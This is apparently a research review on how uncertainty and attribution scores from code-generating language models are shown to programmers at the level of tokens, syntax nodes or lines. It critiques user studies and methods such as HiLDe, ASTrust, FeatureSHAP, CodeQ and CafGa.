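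An older method, *R-U-SURE?* (Johnson, Tarlow and Walder, 2023), doesn't need edit data. It samples several programs from the model, treats each as something the user might have wanted, and marks the regions of a suggestion that the user would most likely have to change. Its uncertainty estimates were more accurate than token probabilities on three kinds of programming assistance. But it can't detect a mistake that the model makes consistently. In the sleep example, about 94% of samples would contain `60`, so the method would probably treat it as safe.

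### Highlighting decisions in HiLDe

The closest follow-up with programmers uses a second language model to decide which uncertain tokens matter. Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025), in *HiLDe*, built a coding assistant that highlights important choices and offers alternatives. It works in four steps:

1. One model writes the code and keeps a list of the other tokens it considered at each point.
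2. For each alternative token, the same model continues the code to the end of the line.
3. A second model compares this line with the original. It classifies the change as significant, minor or incorrect, scores its importance from 0 to 1 and writes a short explanation.
4. HiLDe adjusts the entropy at each point to take account of these scores and highlights the points where it is still high.

In the sleep example, the alternatives to `delay` are only other names, so `delay` should no longer be highlighted. The alternative to `60` is `3600`, which would change how long the program waits. If the second model classifies this change as important, `60` could be highlighted despite its probability of 0.94. HiLDe also shows each alternative as a longer piece of code with an explanation, which is close to what participants in the earlier study asked for.

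Anaya González and colleagues tested HiLDe with 18 people, 16 of them students. Each did two programming tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant, which used the same model but offered up to five complete alternatives instead of highlights. The model tended to write insecure code for these tasks, which included storing a password. The researchers didn't tell participants to focus on security.

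Participants' code had 31% fewer vulnerabilities with HiLDe than with the ordinary assistant, an average of 2.67 per person compared with 3.89. Of the 42 deliberate security repairs the researchers counted, participants made 71% with HiLDe. Every password solution written with the ordinary assistant used an insecure method of scrambling the password, and that assistant never suggested the stronger methods that HiLDe listed.

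HiLDe's alternatives didn't cover everything. In a task about restricting access to a folder, no one using HiLDe protected against links that lead outside it. One person using the ordinary assistant did, after reading external documentation.

Participants took about twice as long to accept a suggestion with HiLDe, 76 seconds instead of 36. Vasconcelos and colleagues had counted faster work as a benefit, but for security, people may need the extra time to consider the options. Participants seemed to agree that whether slower work is better depends on the task. Several valued HiLDe for unfamiliar work but preferred the ordinary assistant when they wanted a quick answer.

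Ratings on five NASA-TLX questions did not differ significantly between the assistants. Mental demand, for example, was 2.0 out of 5 with HiLDe and 1.9 without it. But three participants found HiLDe overwhelming at times, especially when its alternatives weren't useful. One said having to consider unnecessary possibilities had hindered their thinking. The researchers had already tried to limit the highlights to a handful because people in early trials found too many overwhelming.

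The experiment doesn't show how much the highlights contributed. HiLDe also offered more varied alternatives and explained them, and the researchers had adjusted the second model's instructions to bring out security issues. A list of security warnings without highlights might have worked as well. Still, the results show that programmers can use information attached to single tokens when it comes with a reason and a possible fix.

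*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that software engineers trusted an AI reviewer significantly more when it linked its reasons to particular code changes than when it gave no explanation. This result comes from trust ratings, so it doesn't show whether the engineers found more errors or accepted more bad advice.

### Showing code in larger pieces

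None of these experiments gave programmers the same uncertainty scores for both tokens and larger units. In *From Tokens to Structure*, Su, Brasser and colleagues (2026) compared units of different sizes, but for displaying the code itself. They tracked the eye movements of 53 programmers, most of them with a few years' experience, reading short Java programs. One program appeared all at once, one a character at a time and one in grammatical pieces, with the outline of a loop appearing first, then its conditions and then its contents.

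People looked at fewer places, and for longer, when the code appeared gradually than when it appeared all at once. Their fixations were longer and more varied when the code appeared in grammatical pieces than when it appeared one character at a time, and they said the grammatical pieces helped them see the overall structure. Su and colleagues suggest that people may have been processing the code more deeply, though long fixations are an ambiguous sign. The grammatical version also changed the order in which the code appeared, so the effect may have come from seeing the outline first rather than from the size of the pieces.

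## Grouping tokens into units of code

A tool that scores names, lines or functions usually starts with token scores. It has to choose how large the units should be, work out which unit each token belongs to, and combine the token scores in each unit into one. These choices can change what a programmer sees even when the model and its probabilities stay the same.

### Matching tokens to the syntax tree

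*Towards More Trustworthy and Interpretable LLMs for Code through Syntax-Grounded Explanations* (Palacio, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) presents ASTrust, a tool that shows a model's token probabilities on the abstract syntax tree (AST) of the code. The parser records which characters each node covers, so ASTrust can find the tokens within each node.

In their 2023 paper on an earlier version of the tool, Palacio and colleagues use the example of a function with the parameters `(string, character)`. The tokenizer splits the names into `str`, `ing`, `char` and `acter`. The tool assigns the first two tokens to the leaf for `string` and the other two to the leaf for `character`. The comma and each bracket have their own leaves, so seven tokens become five leaves.

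This works as long as every token fits inside one leaf. The ASTrust paper asserts that no token belongs to more than one leaf, although a leaf can contain several tokens. But in the `readFile` example, the token `(path` contains a bracket and a name, which are separate leaves. That example is invented, but real tokens can also contain parts of several leaves, which accounts for some of the mismatches that Meister measured.

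When a token overlaps several parts of the code, Esmaeili's TokenScope assigns it to the part with the highest priority, and names rank above brackets. In the first line of `readFile`, the 0.55 for `(path` would go to `path`, and the opening bracket would get no score. This can hide the reason for a low score. For example, the model's uncertainty might be about whether the function should take any parameters, which concerns the bracket, but the display would show it as uncertainty about the name.

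The method also needs code that a parser can read. TokenScope's structural analysis covers only Python and may fail on incomplete or invalid code. Code assistants often produce incomplete code because they suggest completions while the programmer is still typing.

### Choosing the size of the unit

TokenScope can show scores for tokens, expressions, statements, lines or blocks. `readFile` has sixteen tokens, three lines and one block. Its statements are harder to count because Python's grammar treats everything indented under `with` as part of the `with` statement, so a statement score could cover both the second and third lines.

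Averaging scores over larger units of code weakens the warning on the closing bracket after `path`. The bracket scores 0.60, but the average is 0.85 for the expression `open(path)` and 0.90 for the whole `with` statement.

Moving from tokens to a syntax tree doesn't necessarily reduce the number of scores, because a tree also has nodes for expressions, statements and blocks. In the main dataset that Palacio and colleagues used for ASTrust, the average piece of code had 104 tokens but 166 nodes. The examples in their user study had fewer nodes than tokens, but the largest still had 117 nodes. Showing a score at every node gives programmers about as much to read as showing one at every token, so a tool has to hide most of the tree to simplify the explanation.

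The size of typical errors also matters. In one example from Gros and Devanbu, GPT-4o's function had a single wrong token, `>=`. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks, models repairing GPT-4o's failing programs changed an average of 7.5 tokens, or 16% of the program. On LiveCodeBench, which has harder problems, they changed an average of 97 tokens, or 46%. A mark on one token or line suits a small error like the wrong `>=`. When nearly half the program has to change, a warning about the whole function may be more useful than dozens of small marks.

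*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) argues for scoring each line of code. With only one score for the whole response, developers still have to check everything, whereas line scores could direct them to the risky parts. This is a good reason to want line scores, but only if the low scores are near the bugs.

### Average, median, highest or lowest

The ASTrust papers give scores for the five leaves in `(string, character)`: 0.07 for the opening bracket, 0.4 for `string`, 0.5 for the comma, 0.1 for `character` and 0.1 for the closing bracket. The score for the whole parameter list is their average, 0.23. ASTrust also lets users choose the median or the highest score, and the researchers used the median in their experiments. Here the median is 0.1 and the highest score is 0.5, so the same code could look probably wrong or as likely to be right as wrong,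 depending on the user's choice.

The table compares these rules on three pieces of code. It also includes the lowest score, which is not one of ASTrust's options.

| Code | Average | Median | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(string, character)` | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| `def readFile(path):` | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| `with open(path) as f:` | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

The median hides the warning on the line with the missing text encoding even more than the average does, because it ignores how low the lowest score is. The highest score is the least useful for finding errors because one confident token can hide low scores on all the others. The lowest score keeps the warning, but it also flags the harmless name `readFile`, and Gros and Devanbu found that it barely improved error detection.

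Averages also depend on length. If one token scores $b$ and the other $n-1$ tokens in a unit score $a$, the average is

$$a - \frac{a-b}{n}$$

With $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.10$, the average is 0.87 for a line of ten tokens and 0.93 for a function of fifty. The same doubtful token lowers the function's average a fifth as much as the line's. A line can therefore look safer just because it is longer.

*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) similarly argues that because one wrong token can break a program, averaging uncertainty over all tokens obscures the uncertainty of the few that matter. The researchers instead averaged the entropy of only the five most uncertain tokens in each program. For Qwen3-14B, an open model, this measure gave a program that passed its tests more confidence than one that failed about 73% of the time, averaged over four sets of tasks. The figure ranged from 81% on one set of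 competition problems to 57% on MBPP, a set of short introductory tasks. Rathnasuriya and Yang also found that, on a version of MBPP, a program's least likely tokens revealed little about whether it failed.

The choice of tokens to average also affects reliability. Ranking programs by entropy on code tokens alone put the passing program higher 72% of the time, while using only comments did so 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A line score may therefore be less reliable if it includes a comment at the end of the line.

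These are scores for whole programs, so they show that averaging can waste information, but not which lines a programmer should check.

### Grouping the prompt before scoring it

Attributions allow a different approach, in which the tool groups the input first and then calculates one score for each group. Vitale and colleagues do this with FeatureSHAP, which computes Shapley values for parts of a prompt instead of tokens. It has three components:

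- **A splitter** divides the input into parts, which they call features. For a written request, GPT-4.1-mini does this and has to copy the text exactly. For code, a parser separates the function's first line from each of its top-level statements.
- **A modifier** deletes different combinations of features.
- **A comparator** measures how similar the model's new output is to the original.

Their example is a prompt with 200 tokens and 8 features. An exact calculation over the tokens would need $2^{200}$ versions of the prompt, while one over the features would need only $2^8$, or 256. This is a strong practical argument for grouping tokens, whether or not people find the result easier to read.

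Grouping tokens before computing scores can also give a different result from adding up token scores afterwards. Suppose a model produces the right code only if the prompt contains `read`, `File` and `path`. Each token gets a Shapley value of 1/3, so `readFile` gets 2/3 in total. If the tool treats `readFile` as one feature from the start, `readFile` and `path` get 1/2 each. The second result is arguably fairer, because `readFile` no longer gets a higher score for being split into two tokens.

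The scores still depend on how GPT-4.1-mini divides the request into features. In one of the examples that Vitale and colleagues give the model to show it how, the words "Note that:" are a separate feature, and one sentence is split into two features.

Larger features also hide which of their parts mattered. In one example, the first line of a function called `create_instance` gets 46% of the credit for the model's summary. That score covers both the function's name and its parameters, so a developer would have to guess which of them influenced the summary. The name seems more likely, since the summary begins "Creates a new compute instance".

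The comparator for code, CodeBLEU, uses word sequences, syntax and the flow of data between variables. Like TokenSHAP's comparison of shared words, it would probably miss the difference between `3600` and `60` in the sleep example, because the syntax and data flow are the same.

### Can FeatureSHAP recognise irrelevant text?

Vitale and colleagues tested FeatureSHAP by adding an irrelevant feature to prompts for writing or summarising code. They kept only the cases where the model's output stayed exactly the same, so the added feature should score close to zero.

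They first added nonsense to the prompts, such as a sentence about zebras finding their way through caves. FeatureSHAP gave the nonsense an average of 0.010 to 0.049 of the total credit, depending on the model and task, while randomly assigned scores gave it 0.161 to 0.194. In a harder version, they added text from another prompt in the same dataset and also asked GPT-5-mini to estimate each feature's importance from the prompt and the output. The table shows the average score for the added text in this version.

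| Task | Model | FeatureSHAP | GPT-5-mini | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 0.009 | 0.028 | 0.157 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.170 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.146 |
| | GPT-4.1-nano | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.163 |
| Summarising code | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 0.034 | 0.025 | 0.163 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.180 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.166 |
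| | GPT-4.1-nano | 0.035 | 0.031 | 0.190 |

FeatureSHAP's median was zero in every row. Its average was higher than GPT-5-mini's in three of the eight rows because it occasionally gave the added text a fairly large score. In case-by-case statistical tests, FeatureSHAP did significantly better in six rows, and there was no significant difference in the other two.

Recognising irrelevant text is a fairly easy test of faithfulness. GPT-5-mini did nearly as well without testing how the other model responded to different prompts, probably because a request about zebras or binary search looks out of place to any reader. The selection of cases also helped FeatureSHAP. In every selected case, deleting the added text from the full prompt had no effect, and this is one of the comparisons used to calculate a Shapley value. For GPT-4.1-nano writing code, the selection left only 54 of the 1,140 tasks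 in the harder version.

Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that low scores for irrelevant text are necessary but not sufficient. The test doesn't show that FeatureSHAP ranks the relevant parts of a prompt correctly. They also didn't run a token-level method on the same prompts, so the results don't show that grouping made the attributions more accurate.

### Pooling scores over many programs

Once a tool has assigned tokens to categories such as loops or names, it can combine the scores from thousands of programs into a global explanation. ASTrust does this with ten categories. For example, it counts both an `if` keyword and a whole `if` statement as "decisions", and names and text strings as "natural language".

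Palacio and colleagues applied this method to twelve open models with up to 2.7 billion parameters. They measured the probability each model gave to the next token in code from GitHub. The best model, a version of CodeGen trained on Python, scored 0.94 on "scope" and 0.73 on natural language. The weakest, GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters, scored 0.74 on loops but 0.32 on natural language. The researchers suggest that models trained mostly on ordinary text do well on loops because words like "for" and "while" have similar meanings in English.

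A low score for a category doesn't necessarily reveal a weakness, because names and strings often have many good alternatives, like `delay` in the sleep example.

To check that the category scores were meaningful, the researchers tested whether the scores affected the model's loss, which is its average surprisal on the code. They found a causal link after controlling for properties such as code length. But the loss is calculated from the same token probabilities as the category scores. When the probabilities of loop tokens rise, the loss falls by definition, so the link is little evidence that ASTrust explains the model.

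Palacio and colleagues note that ASTrust depends on well-calibrated token probabilities, and cite Spiess and colleagues as support. That work supports ASTrust's global use, which concerns existing code, much better than its use on newly generated code.

CodeQ, Khati and colleagues' method, pools rationales instead of probabilities. It replaces every token in a rationale with its category and combines the results from many outputs. In one example, the rationale for the token `else` includes `if`, `self`, `context` and a line break. After the replacement, a developer can see that a conditional influenced the prediction, but not which `if` it was. Khati and colleagues acknowledge that this step discards the tokens' positions.

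They applied CodeQ to codeparrot-small, a model with 110 million parameters, using 400 prompts and 30 outputs per prompt. They concluded that the model relies much more on surface features of the syntax than on program logic. The table shows some of the categories for the first 100 prompts, which contained the beginning of a function.

| Category | Average number of uses in rationales | Median influence |
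|---|---|---|
| Errors | 180,000 | 0.063 |
| Expressions | 117,000 | 0.060 |
| Identifiers (names) | 69,300 | 0.065 |
| Punctuation | 36,600 | 0.058 |
| Conditionals | 328 | 0.070 |
| Loops | 261 | 0.092 |
| Exceptions | 43 | 0.187 |

The counts support the conclusion less than they seem to, because they aren't adjusted for how common each category is. Programs have far more names and brackets than loop keywords, so a model that picked tokens at random would also seem to favor surface features. The last column suggests the opposite, since the typical influence of loops and exceptions was greater than that of punctuation.

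The largest category, "errors", makes up about 30% of all uses. It probably contains code that the parser couldn't interpret, because these prompts stop partway through a function. If so, developers can learn almost nothing from the label most often used to explain the model's behaviour.

Pooling can also make a result look more reliable than it is. The strongest influence Khati and colleagues report for these prompts is that of exceptions on punctuation, at 0.647. But exceptions appeared in rationales only 43 times on average, with a standard deviation of 52, and the table of influences doesn't show how few cases the value is based on.

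The choice between counting and averaging also matters in a second experiment, in which CodeQ explained how a model wrote tests for Java methods. The fields of the class (its stored variables) had the lowest average influence on the tests, 0.006, but contributed the most tokens, about 11,000. A developer could reasonably conclude from the average that the fields mattered least, or from the count that they mattered most.

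### CodeQ's entropy argument

Khati and colleagues argue that grouping turns noisy token data into a clear signal. Their main evidence is that entropy fell by 46% to 52% when they replaced tokens with categories. They say this confirms that the signal is not a statistical artefact of combining the data.

But grouping can never raise entropy. If every token belongs to one category, then

$$H(\text{tokens}) = H(\text{categories}) + H(\text{tokens} \mid \text{categories})$$

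The last term is the uncertainty about the token that remains once the category is known. It can't be negative, so the entropy of the categories is never higher than that of the tokens.

Suppose that `if`, `elif`, `(` and `)` appear equally often in the rationales, so their entropy is 2 bits. Grouping `if` with `elif` and `(` with `)` lowers it by 50%, to 1 bit. Grouping `if` with `(` and `elif` with `)` lowers it by the same amount, although these categories make no sense. A single category called "code" would get the best possible result on this test, an entropy of zero, but give the least useful explanation. A fall in entropy therefore shows that the categories discard detail, but not that they keep the right detail. Comparing CodeQ's categories with random ones of the same sizes would have been a better test.

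The reported numbers are also too high. Khati and colleagues describe the second entropy as that of the category frequencies, and report values of 9.74 to 9.98 bits for their four sets of prompts. Their table has 30 categories, so the entropy can be at most $\log_2 30 \approx 4.9$ bits, and the listed frequencies give about 3.0 bits. Even if they had counted every pair of categories, one influencing the other, the maximum for the 900 pairs would be 9.81 bits, and three of the four values exceed that.

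The token entropies have the same problem. The highest is 20.89 bits, which requires at least 1.9 million different items. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, like GPT-2's, allows at most 15.6 bits. The researchers may have calculated both entropies over individual entries in their data instead of over distinct tokens and categories. If so, some of the fall in entropy could be due to there being fewer entries after grouping.

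Their other evidence is that the median influence rose about sixfold, from below 0.012 for tokens to between 0.06 and 0.07 for most categories. Sorting the same values into categories couldn't cause this rise. In every category except the rarest, at least half of the values are 0.025 or higher, so the median of all the values must be at least about 0.025. The token and category medians must therefore come from different sets of values, perhaps because one set includes many zeros.

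None of this shows that CodeQ's categories are bad. Khati and colleagues accept that other categories are possible and might change the results, but argue that some grouping is necessary to make explanations understandable. They may be right, but entropy can't establish that, so it has to be tested with people using the explanations.

### When averages stop tracking confusion

Rong, Sefidi Esfahani and colleagues (2026), in *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?*, tested whether perplexity, which can signal confusion at single tokens, can also signal how understandable whole pieces of code are. The perplexity of a token is 1 divided by its probability, so a token with a probability of 0.01 has a perplexity of 100. Abdelsalam and colleagues had earlier found that high-perplexity tokens tend to confuse programmers, as measured by eye tracking and brain activity.

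Rong and colleagues calculated perplexity for three sets of existing code and compared it with how well people understood the code:

- **50 Java methods**, which 63 people read and answered questions about. The correlation between a method's overall perplexity and its difficulty was 0.18.
- **20 short Python and JavaScript functions**, whose output students had to predict. The correlation was 0.26.
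- **171 changes that reviewers had suggested to make code easier to understand.** The original version had the higher perplexity in 47% of cases, about what guessing would give.

Neither correlation was statistically significant. Using each piece's most surprising token instead of its overall perplexity gave correlations of 0.23 and 0.33, which were also not significant. The samples were small, so a correlation would have to reach about 0.28 to be significant with 50 methods, and about 0.45 with 20 functions. A weak relationship is therefore still possible, as the researchers acknowledge, but these results don't justify using one number to measure how hard a function is to understand.

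A few tokens with extreme perplexity were part of the problem. Some were in conditions and loops, where a surprise might well confuse a reader, but others were in type names, literals and separators. In a typical token category, the perplexity at the 95th percentile was about 75 times the median. Limiting each method's highest values cut the ratio to about 4, but the limit treated a confusing condition the same way as a rare name.

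Grouping the tokens by their role in the syntax tree didn't remove the extremes, which also appeared in expressions and whole statements. Perplexity was also higher near the start of a method, where the model has less context. This would also raise the perplexity of the name `readFile`.

People also disagree about which code is hard. For half of the Java methods, between 40% and 60% of the answers were correct. When the researchers left these methods out, the correlations were still not significant and varied with the model used to calculate perplexity. After a similar exclusion for the 20 functions, the correlation between median perplexity and difficulty was negative for every model tested.

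Abdelsalam and colleagues had an easier task. Their code was short, and they had planted the confusing parts themselves, so they knew where to compare perplexity with confusion. A score for a whole method combines confusing parts with many tokens that nobody finds difficult.

Rong and colleagues recommend combining perplexity over meaningful units such as expressions, conditions and statements, after correcting for a token's position and filtering out rare names and literals. This is a plausible compromise between tokens and whole functions, but they haven't tested whether it predicts what people understand. Their study is also about how hard code is to read, and readable code can still be wrong. For example, `delay = hours * 60` would probably score well on both perplexity and readability, but it is wrong if the delay should be in seconds.

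## What developers said about explanations at different levels

Several teams have built tools that explain code models at a level above tokens, and have surveyed people about those tools. Only one of these surveys showed some participants a token-level display for comparison.

### A row of tokens or a syntax tree

Palacio and colleagues ran that survey for ASTrust, which puts token probabilities on a program's syntax tree. They invited 50 people with experience of machine learning and software engineering, and kept 24 usable responses. Participants looked at four Python functions that a small model had completed, each containing an error such as an undefined variable or a missing bracket. They tried to explain what had gone wrong, then rated the display they had seen.

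The survey had four versions, and each person got one. The first had no explanation. The second listed the tokens in a row with their probabilities. The other two showed a syntax tree with a score at every node, one for the whole function (the complete tree) and the other for only the part the model had written (the partial tree).

| Participants who said that | Token sequence | Partial tree | Complete tree |
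|---|---|---|---|
| The display was unnecessarily complex | 42% | 14% | 67% |
| It was easy to read and use | 29% | 57% | 17% |
| The information was useful | 50% | 39% | 42% |
| The display was useful for explaining the model's behaviour | 57% | 42% | 50% |
| The model was highly reliable | 29% | 0% | 0% |

Palacio and colleagues don't give the group sizes, but the percentages are consistent with groups of seven people for the token sequence, seven for the partial tree and six for the complete tree.

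Developers found the tree easier to read than the tokens only after the researchers had trimmed it. They rated the complete tree worse than the tokens on both complexity and readability. The two trees use the same units and differ only in how much of the function they cover, so the amount shown may have mattered more than the type of unit.

With groups this small, though, all of these differences could be due to chance. Four of seven people found the partial tree easy to read, compared with two of seven for the tokens. If the displays were equally readable, a difference at least that large would turn up in about 59% of such surveys. For the biggest difference, between the complexity ratings of the two trees, the figure is about 10%.

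The token sequence got the highest ratings for usefulness, and no participant saw both it and a tree, yet Palacio and colleagues conclude that people preferred the trees. To compare the tokens with the trees, the researchers merged the two tree groups using a weighted average. They report 43.57% for useful information, which can't be an average because it is higher than the figure for either tree. Counting the answers directly gives about 40%. For complexity, the trees are slightly worse than the tokens in the merged figures (44% against 42%) but slightly better in the direct count (38% against 43%).

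The development of the survey also gives some reason to doubt the claim that tokens overload developers. Palacio and colleagues first planned to test only the complete tree against no explanation. After a pilot with ten people, they decided that a fair comparison needed a simpler display, so they added the token sequence.

The last row of the table is the best argument for the trees. Two of the seven people who saw tokens called the model highly reliable, and none of the 13 who saw a tree did. Palacio and colleagues count distrust as a success because every example contained an error. But the survey included no correct completions, so a display that made people distrust all generated code, good or bad, would get a perfect score. The published table also has no figures for people who saw no explanation, so we can't tell whether the trees lowered trust or the tokens raised it. Chance alone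 would produce a split like this about one time in nine.

The written answers suggest that the scores changed how people explained the errors. Participants without an explanation often blamed the model's training. Those with scores pointed to low probabilities, and one wrote, "The probabilities are very low so the predictions are not correct". Palacio and colleagues take such answers as a sign of insight, but the same reasoning would lead a programmer to reject the harmless name `delay` in the sleep example. It couldn't mislead participants much in this survey because all the code was faulty.

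Participants liked the colours and the score on each token best, and disliked seeing scores for spaces and punctuation. Leaving punctuation out would make a display tidier but remove the warning on the bracket in `readFile`. Some people with the partial tree thought it left out important details, while some with the complete tree complained of too much information. Others suggested letting users collapse parts of the tree.

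### CodeQ and the explanations people would have given

Khati and colleagues surveyed 37 people about CodeQ, which sorts the tokens that influenced an output into categories such as loops or names. The participants were mostly students, and the rest were researchers. They looked at ten outputs (five Python completions and five Java tests), eight of which were wrong. For each one, they marked the tokens they thought were responsible for part of the output and judged whether the output was correct before they saw CodeQ's explanation.

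Most developers found the explanations informative (78% for completions and 79% for tests). Fewer found them easy to read (52% and 59%), and between a fifth and just over a quarter disagreed that they were. Khati and colleagues infer that the categories are sound but the drawings need work. They may be right, but the survey didn't include another explanation for comparison, so participants who called CodeQ informative may only have meant that it was better than nothing.

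The researchers also asked what CodeQ would be useful for:

| Proposed use | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model | 89% | 0% |
| Interpreting a model's output | 84% | 3% |
| Working out what in the input caused the output | 81% | 8% |
| Choosing data for training and testing | 68% | 11% |
| Debugging a model | 56% | 22% |

These are mainly jobs for model builders, and the participants were guessing, since they hadn't used CodeQ for any of them.

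To compare CodeQ's explanations with the participants' own, Khati and colleagues used Jaccard similarity. For two sets of tokens $A$ and $B$, it is the number of tokens in both divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The score was 0.074 for completions and 0.306 for tests. Two sets of seven tokens with one in common would score 0.077. The tests used a different model, programming language and display style, any of which might explain the higher score.

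Low similarity doesn't always mean disagreement. If a person marks three tokens and the model's rationale contains those three and seventeen others, the similarity is only 0.15. Khati and colleagues also don't report how similar participants' choices were to each other. If two programmers' choices had a similarity of only 0.2, the 0.074 would be less striking.

When participants saw CodeQ's rationales, 53.6% agreed with those for completions and 62% with those for tests. Khati and colleagues treat these figures as more evidence that the model reasons differently from people. I am more struck by how high they are, given how little the rationales had in common with what the participants had just marked.

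 Some people may have noticed something they had missed, while others may have accepted an explanation because it looked reasonable.

Several participants said that the categories were helpful and that token-level methods are too fine-grained. Khati and colleagues cite these comments in support of grouping, while acknowledging that they didn't test a baseline explanation or the use of CodeQ in real work. The comments are a reason to run such a test, but they don't show that these participants would have done worse with token-level explanations.

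### FeatureSHAP's ratings

Vitale and colleagues ran a separate survey about FeatureSHAP, which scores whole pieces of a prompt, such as one requirement. This survey also had 37 participants, whom they recruited from their own academic network. Eighteen were doctoral students, eight were master's students and seven worked in industry.

Each person saw six examples, three of generated code and three of code summaries. The input was shaded by importance, with a percentage for each piece. They rated the explanations' faithfulness and usefulness from 1 to 5. The median was 4 on both measures for both tasks, and most ratings fell between 3 and 5. The second example of each task received lower usefulness ratings, and the second code-generation example had a median of only 3 for faithfulness.

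The faithfulness question was whether the most strongly highlighted parts were also the most important to the output. Participants couldn't observe what the model had relied on, so they could only say whether the highlights matched their own expectations. When a model gets the right answer for an odd reason, participants would rate an accurate explanation poorly and could rate a misleading one highly.

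To assess usefulness, Vitale and colleagues asked whether the highlighting helped people understand the output and whether it would help them accept, change or reject it. They didn't check whether anyone's decisions improved. One participant worried that the highlighting could make their decisions worse: "I might mistakenly accept generated code that does the highlighting things well". This person expected to overlook whatever the highlights left out. Another said that seeing which requirements the model had emphasised would help them rewrite the prompt. This use is more promising because they could check the result by running the new code.

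The final version of the paper, published in August 2026, adds a comparison with TokenSHAP, which scores single tokens. In the harder test with irrelevant text, TokenSHAP assigned the added tokens, in total, an average of 0.049 to 0.123 of the credit, depending on the model and task, compared with at most 0.035 for FeatureSHAP.

This is some evidence that grouping can improve the scores themselves, but the selection of cases again favours FeatureSHAP, which removes the added text as a whole. TokenSHAP removes individual tokens, which can leave part of an irrelevant sentence behind, and that part may well disrupt a model's output more than the full sentence does.

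For code generated by GPT-4.1-nano, an explanation took about 15 seconds and cost about $0.002 with FeatureSHAP, compared with about 51 seconds and $0.015 with TokenSHAP. But the survey participants never saw TokenSHAP's scores, so the comparison can't show which level of detail people understand better.

Vitale and colleagues also checked whether FeatureSHAP divides prompts as a person would. One of them split 400 prompts by hand, and they compared these splits with GPT-4.1-mini's. Their measure takes pairs of positions a fixed distance apart and counts how often the two versions disagree about whether both positions belong to the same piece. The disagreement was 12%, compared with 26% for splitting at the ends of sentences. This is a good result, although it relies on one researcher's judgment of what makes a sensible piece. They acknowledge that other people might divide the prompts differently,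 and call the best level of detail an open challenge.

### Letting users choose the units

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a tool that lets users select and group words, then calculates a score for each group. The researchers tested it on ordinary text, not code.

Their main example is a model that decides whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer who dislikes raw meat. With one score per sentence, the user could see which two sentences mattered, but the scores were too coarse to show whether the model's decision had taken into account that steak tartare was the only dish on offer. The user then split the sentences into phrases and found that "signature and only dish" had a high score.

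CafGa also estimates how well an explanation fits the model's behaviour. It removes the highest-scoring groups first and records how quickly the prediction changes, then does the reverse, adding groups to an empty input. In the restaurant example, this measure was 0.77 for sentences and 0.96 for the user's own groups. This check matters because people who choose their own groups may isolate the words they already believe are important.

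In the first part of the study, ten people made explanations for five kinds of task, such as answering questions about a passage. Six had experience of machine learning and four did not. They then rated CafGa from 1 to 7:

| Statement | Experienced | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to use | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Easy to learn | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| Helpful in understanding the model | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Would like to use it frequently | 4.0 | 3.3 |

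The novices found the tool harder to use than the experienced group did, yet rated its help with understanding slightly higher. Ease-of-use ratings alone would have suggested that the tool had failed them. With only four novices, the difference in understanding means little, but the ratings at least show that a group can find a tool harder to use without finding it less helpful for understanding.

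In the second part, four people who work with AI compared some of these human-made explanations with explanations from two automatic methods, MExGen and PartitionSHAP. They chose the human-made explanation as the most helpful in 64% of comparisons, MExGen's in 28% and PartitionSHAP's in 8%. These percentages are consistent with a total of 36 comparisons.

Boyle and colleagues attribute the result to people dividing text into more meaningful pieces. This is plausible, especially since the human-made explanations did best on questions that combined several facts. But the three methods calculate their scores differently, so the units may not be the only reason. The judges may also have liked the human-made explanations because they contained another person's reasoning. Nobody tested whether the judges could predict the model's answers or spot its mistakes any better.

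### Liking, understanding and deciding

The four studies mostly measured whether people liked the explanations, and whether they thought they understood them and made better decisions with them. A developer can like an explanation without understanding it, or understand it without making a better decision.

| Tool | Opinions collected | Test of understanding | Test of decisions | People saw a token-level alternative |
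|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTrust | Complexity, readability, usefulness, the model's reliability | Written explanations of errors, with no reported score | None | Yes, in a separate group |
| CodeQ | Informativeness, readability, possible uses, agreement | Overlap with people's own rationales, which they gave before seeing CodeQ's | None with CodeQ's help | No |
| FeatureSHAP | Agreement with the highlights, usefulness | None | None | No |
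| CafGa | Ease of use, perceived understanding, preferred explanation | None | None | No |

Khati and colleagues came close to measuring decisions. Their participants judged whether each output was correct before seeing CodeQ's explanation. Asking them again afterwards would have shown how often they changed a wrong judgement to a right one, or the reverse. The researchers would also have needed a group that looked again without CodeQ, because some people might have changed their minds just from looking twice.

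Ratings can be useful. In the timed experiment with highlighted code, programmers rated the edit model's highlights higher than those based on generation probability, and they also worked faster with them. Ratings can also show that a display is so unpleasant that nobody will use it. But the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study were confident that they understood their charts, even though they missed most of the planted problems. The house-price charts that people read fastest also led to the worst answers to what-if questions.

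Such a gap is likely with larger units of code because grouping leaves fewer marks, which people notice and usually welcome, but can also remove a warning, which they can't notice unless they already know about the bug. Someone who sees only the line scores for `readFile` might sincerely rate them above the token scores and still ship the bug.

Volunteers for these surveys may also rate the tools more favorably than most programmers would. All four teams evaluated their own tools, and Vitale and colleagues recruited people they knew. Students and researchers are also more likely than most programmers to find a model's workings interesting in themselves.

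### The missing comparison

None of these studies changed only the size of the unit while giving programmers the same task and scores. The ASTrust survey came closest, but its displays also differed in layout and number of scores.

A direct test could display one set of token scores for each program by token, by expression and by line. For `readFile`, all three displays would start from the same sixteen scores and appear on the code itself, with the same colours and the same note on how to read them. Each programmer would use all three displays in random order, on different programs, and decide whether to accept or change each program.

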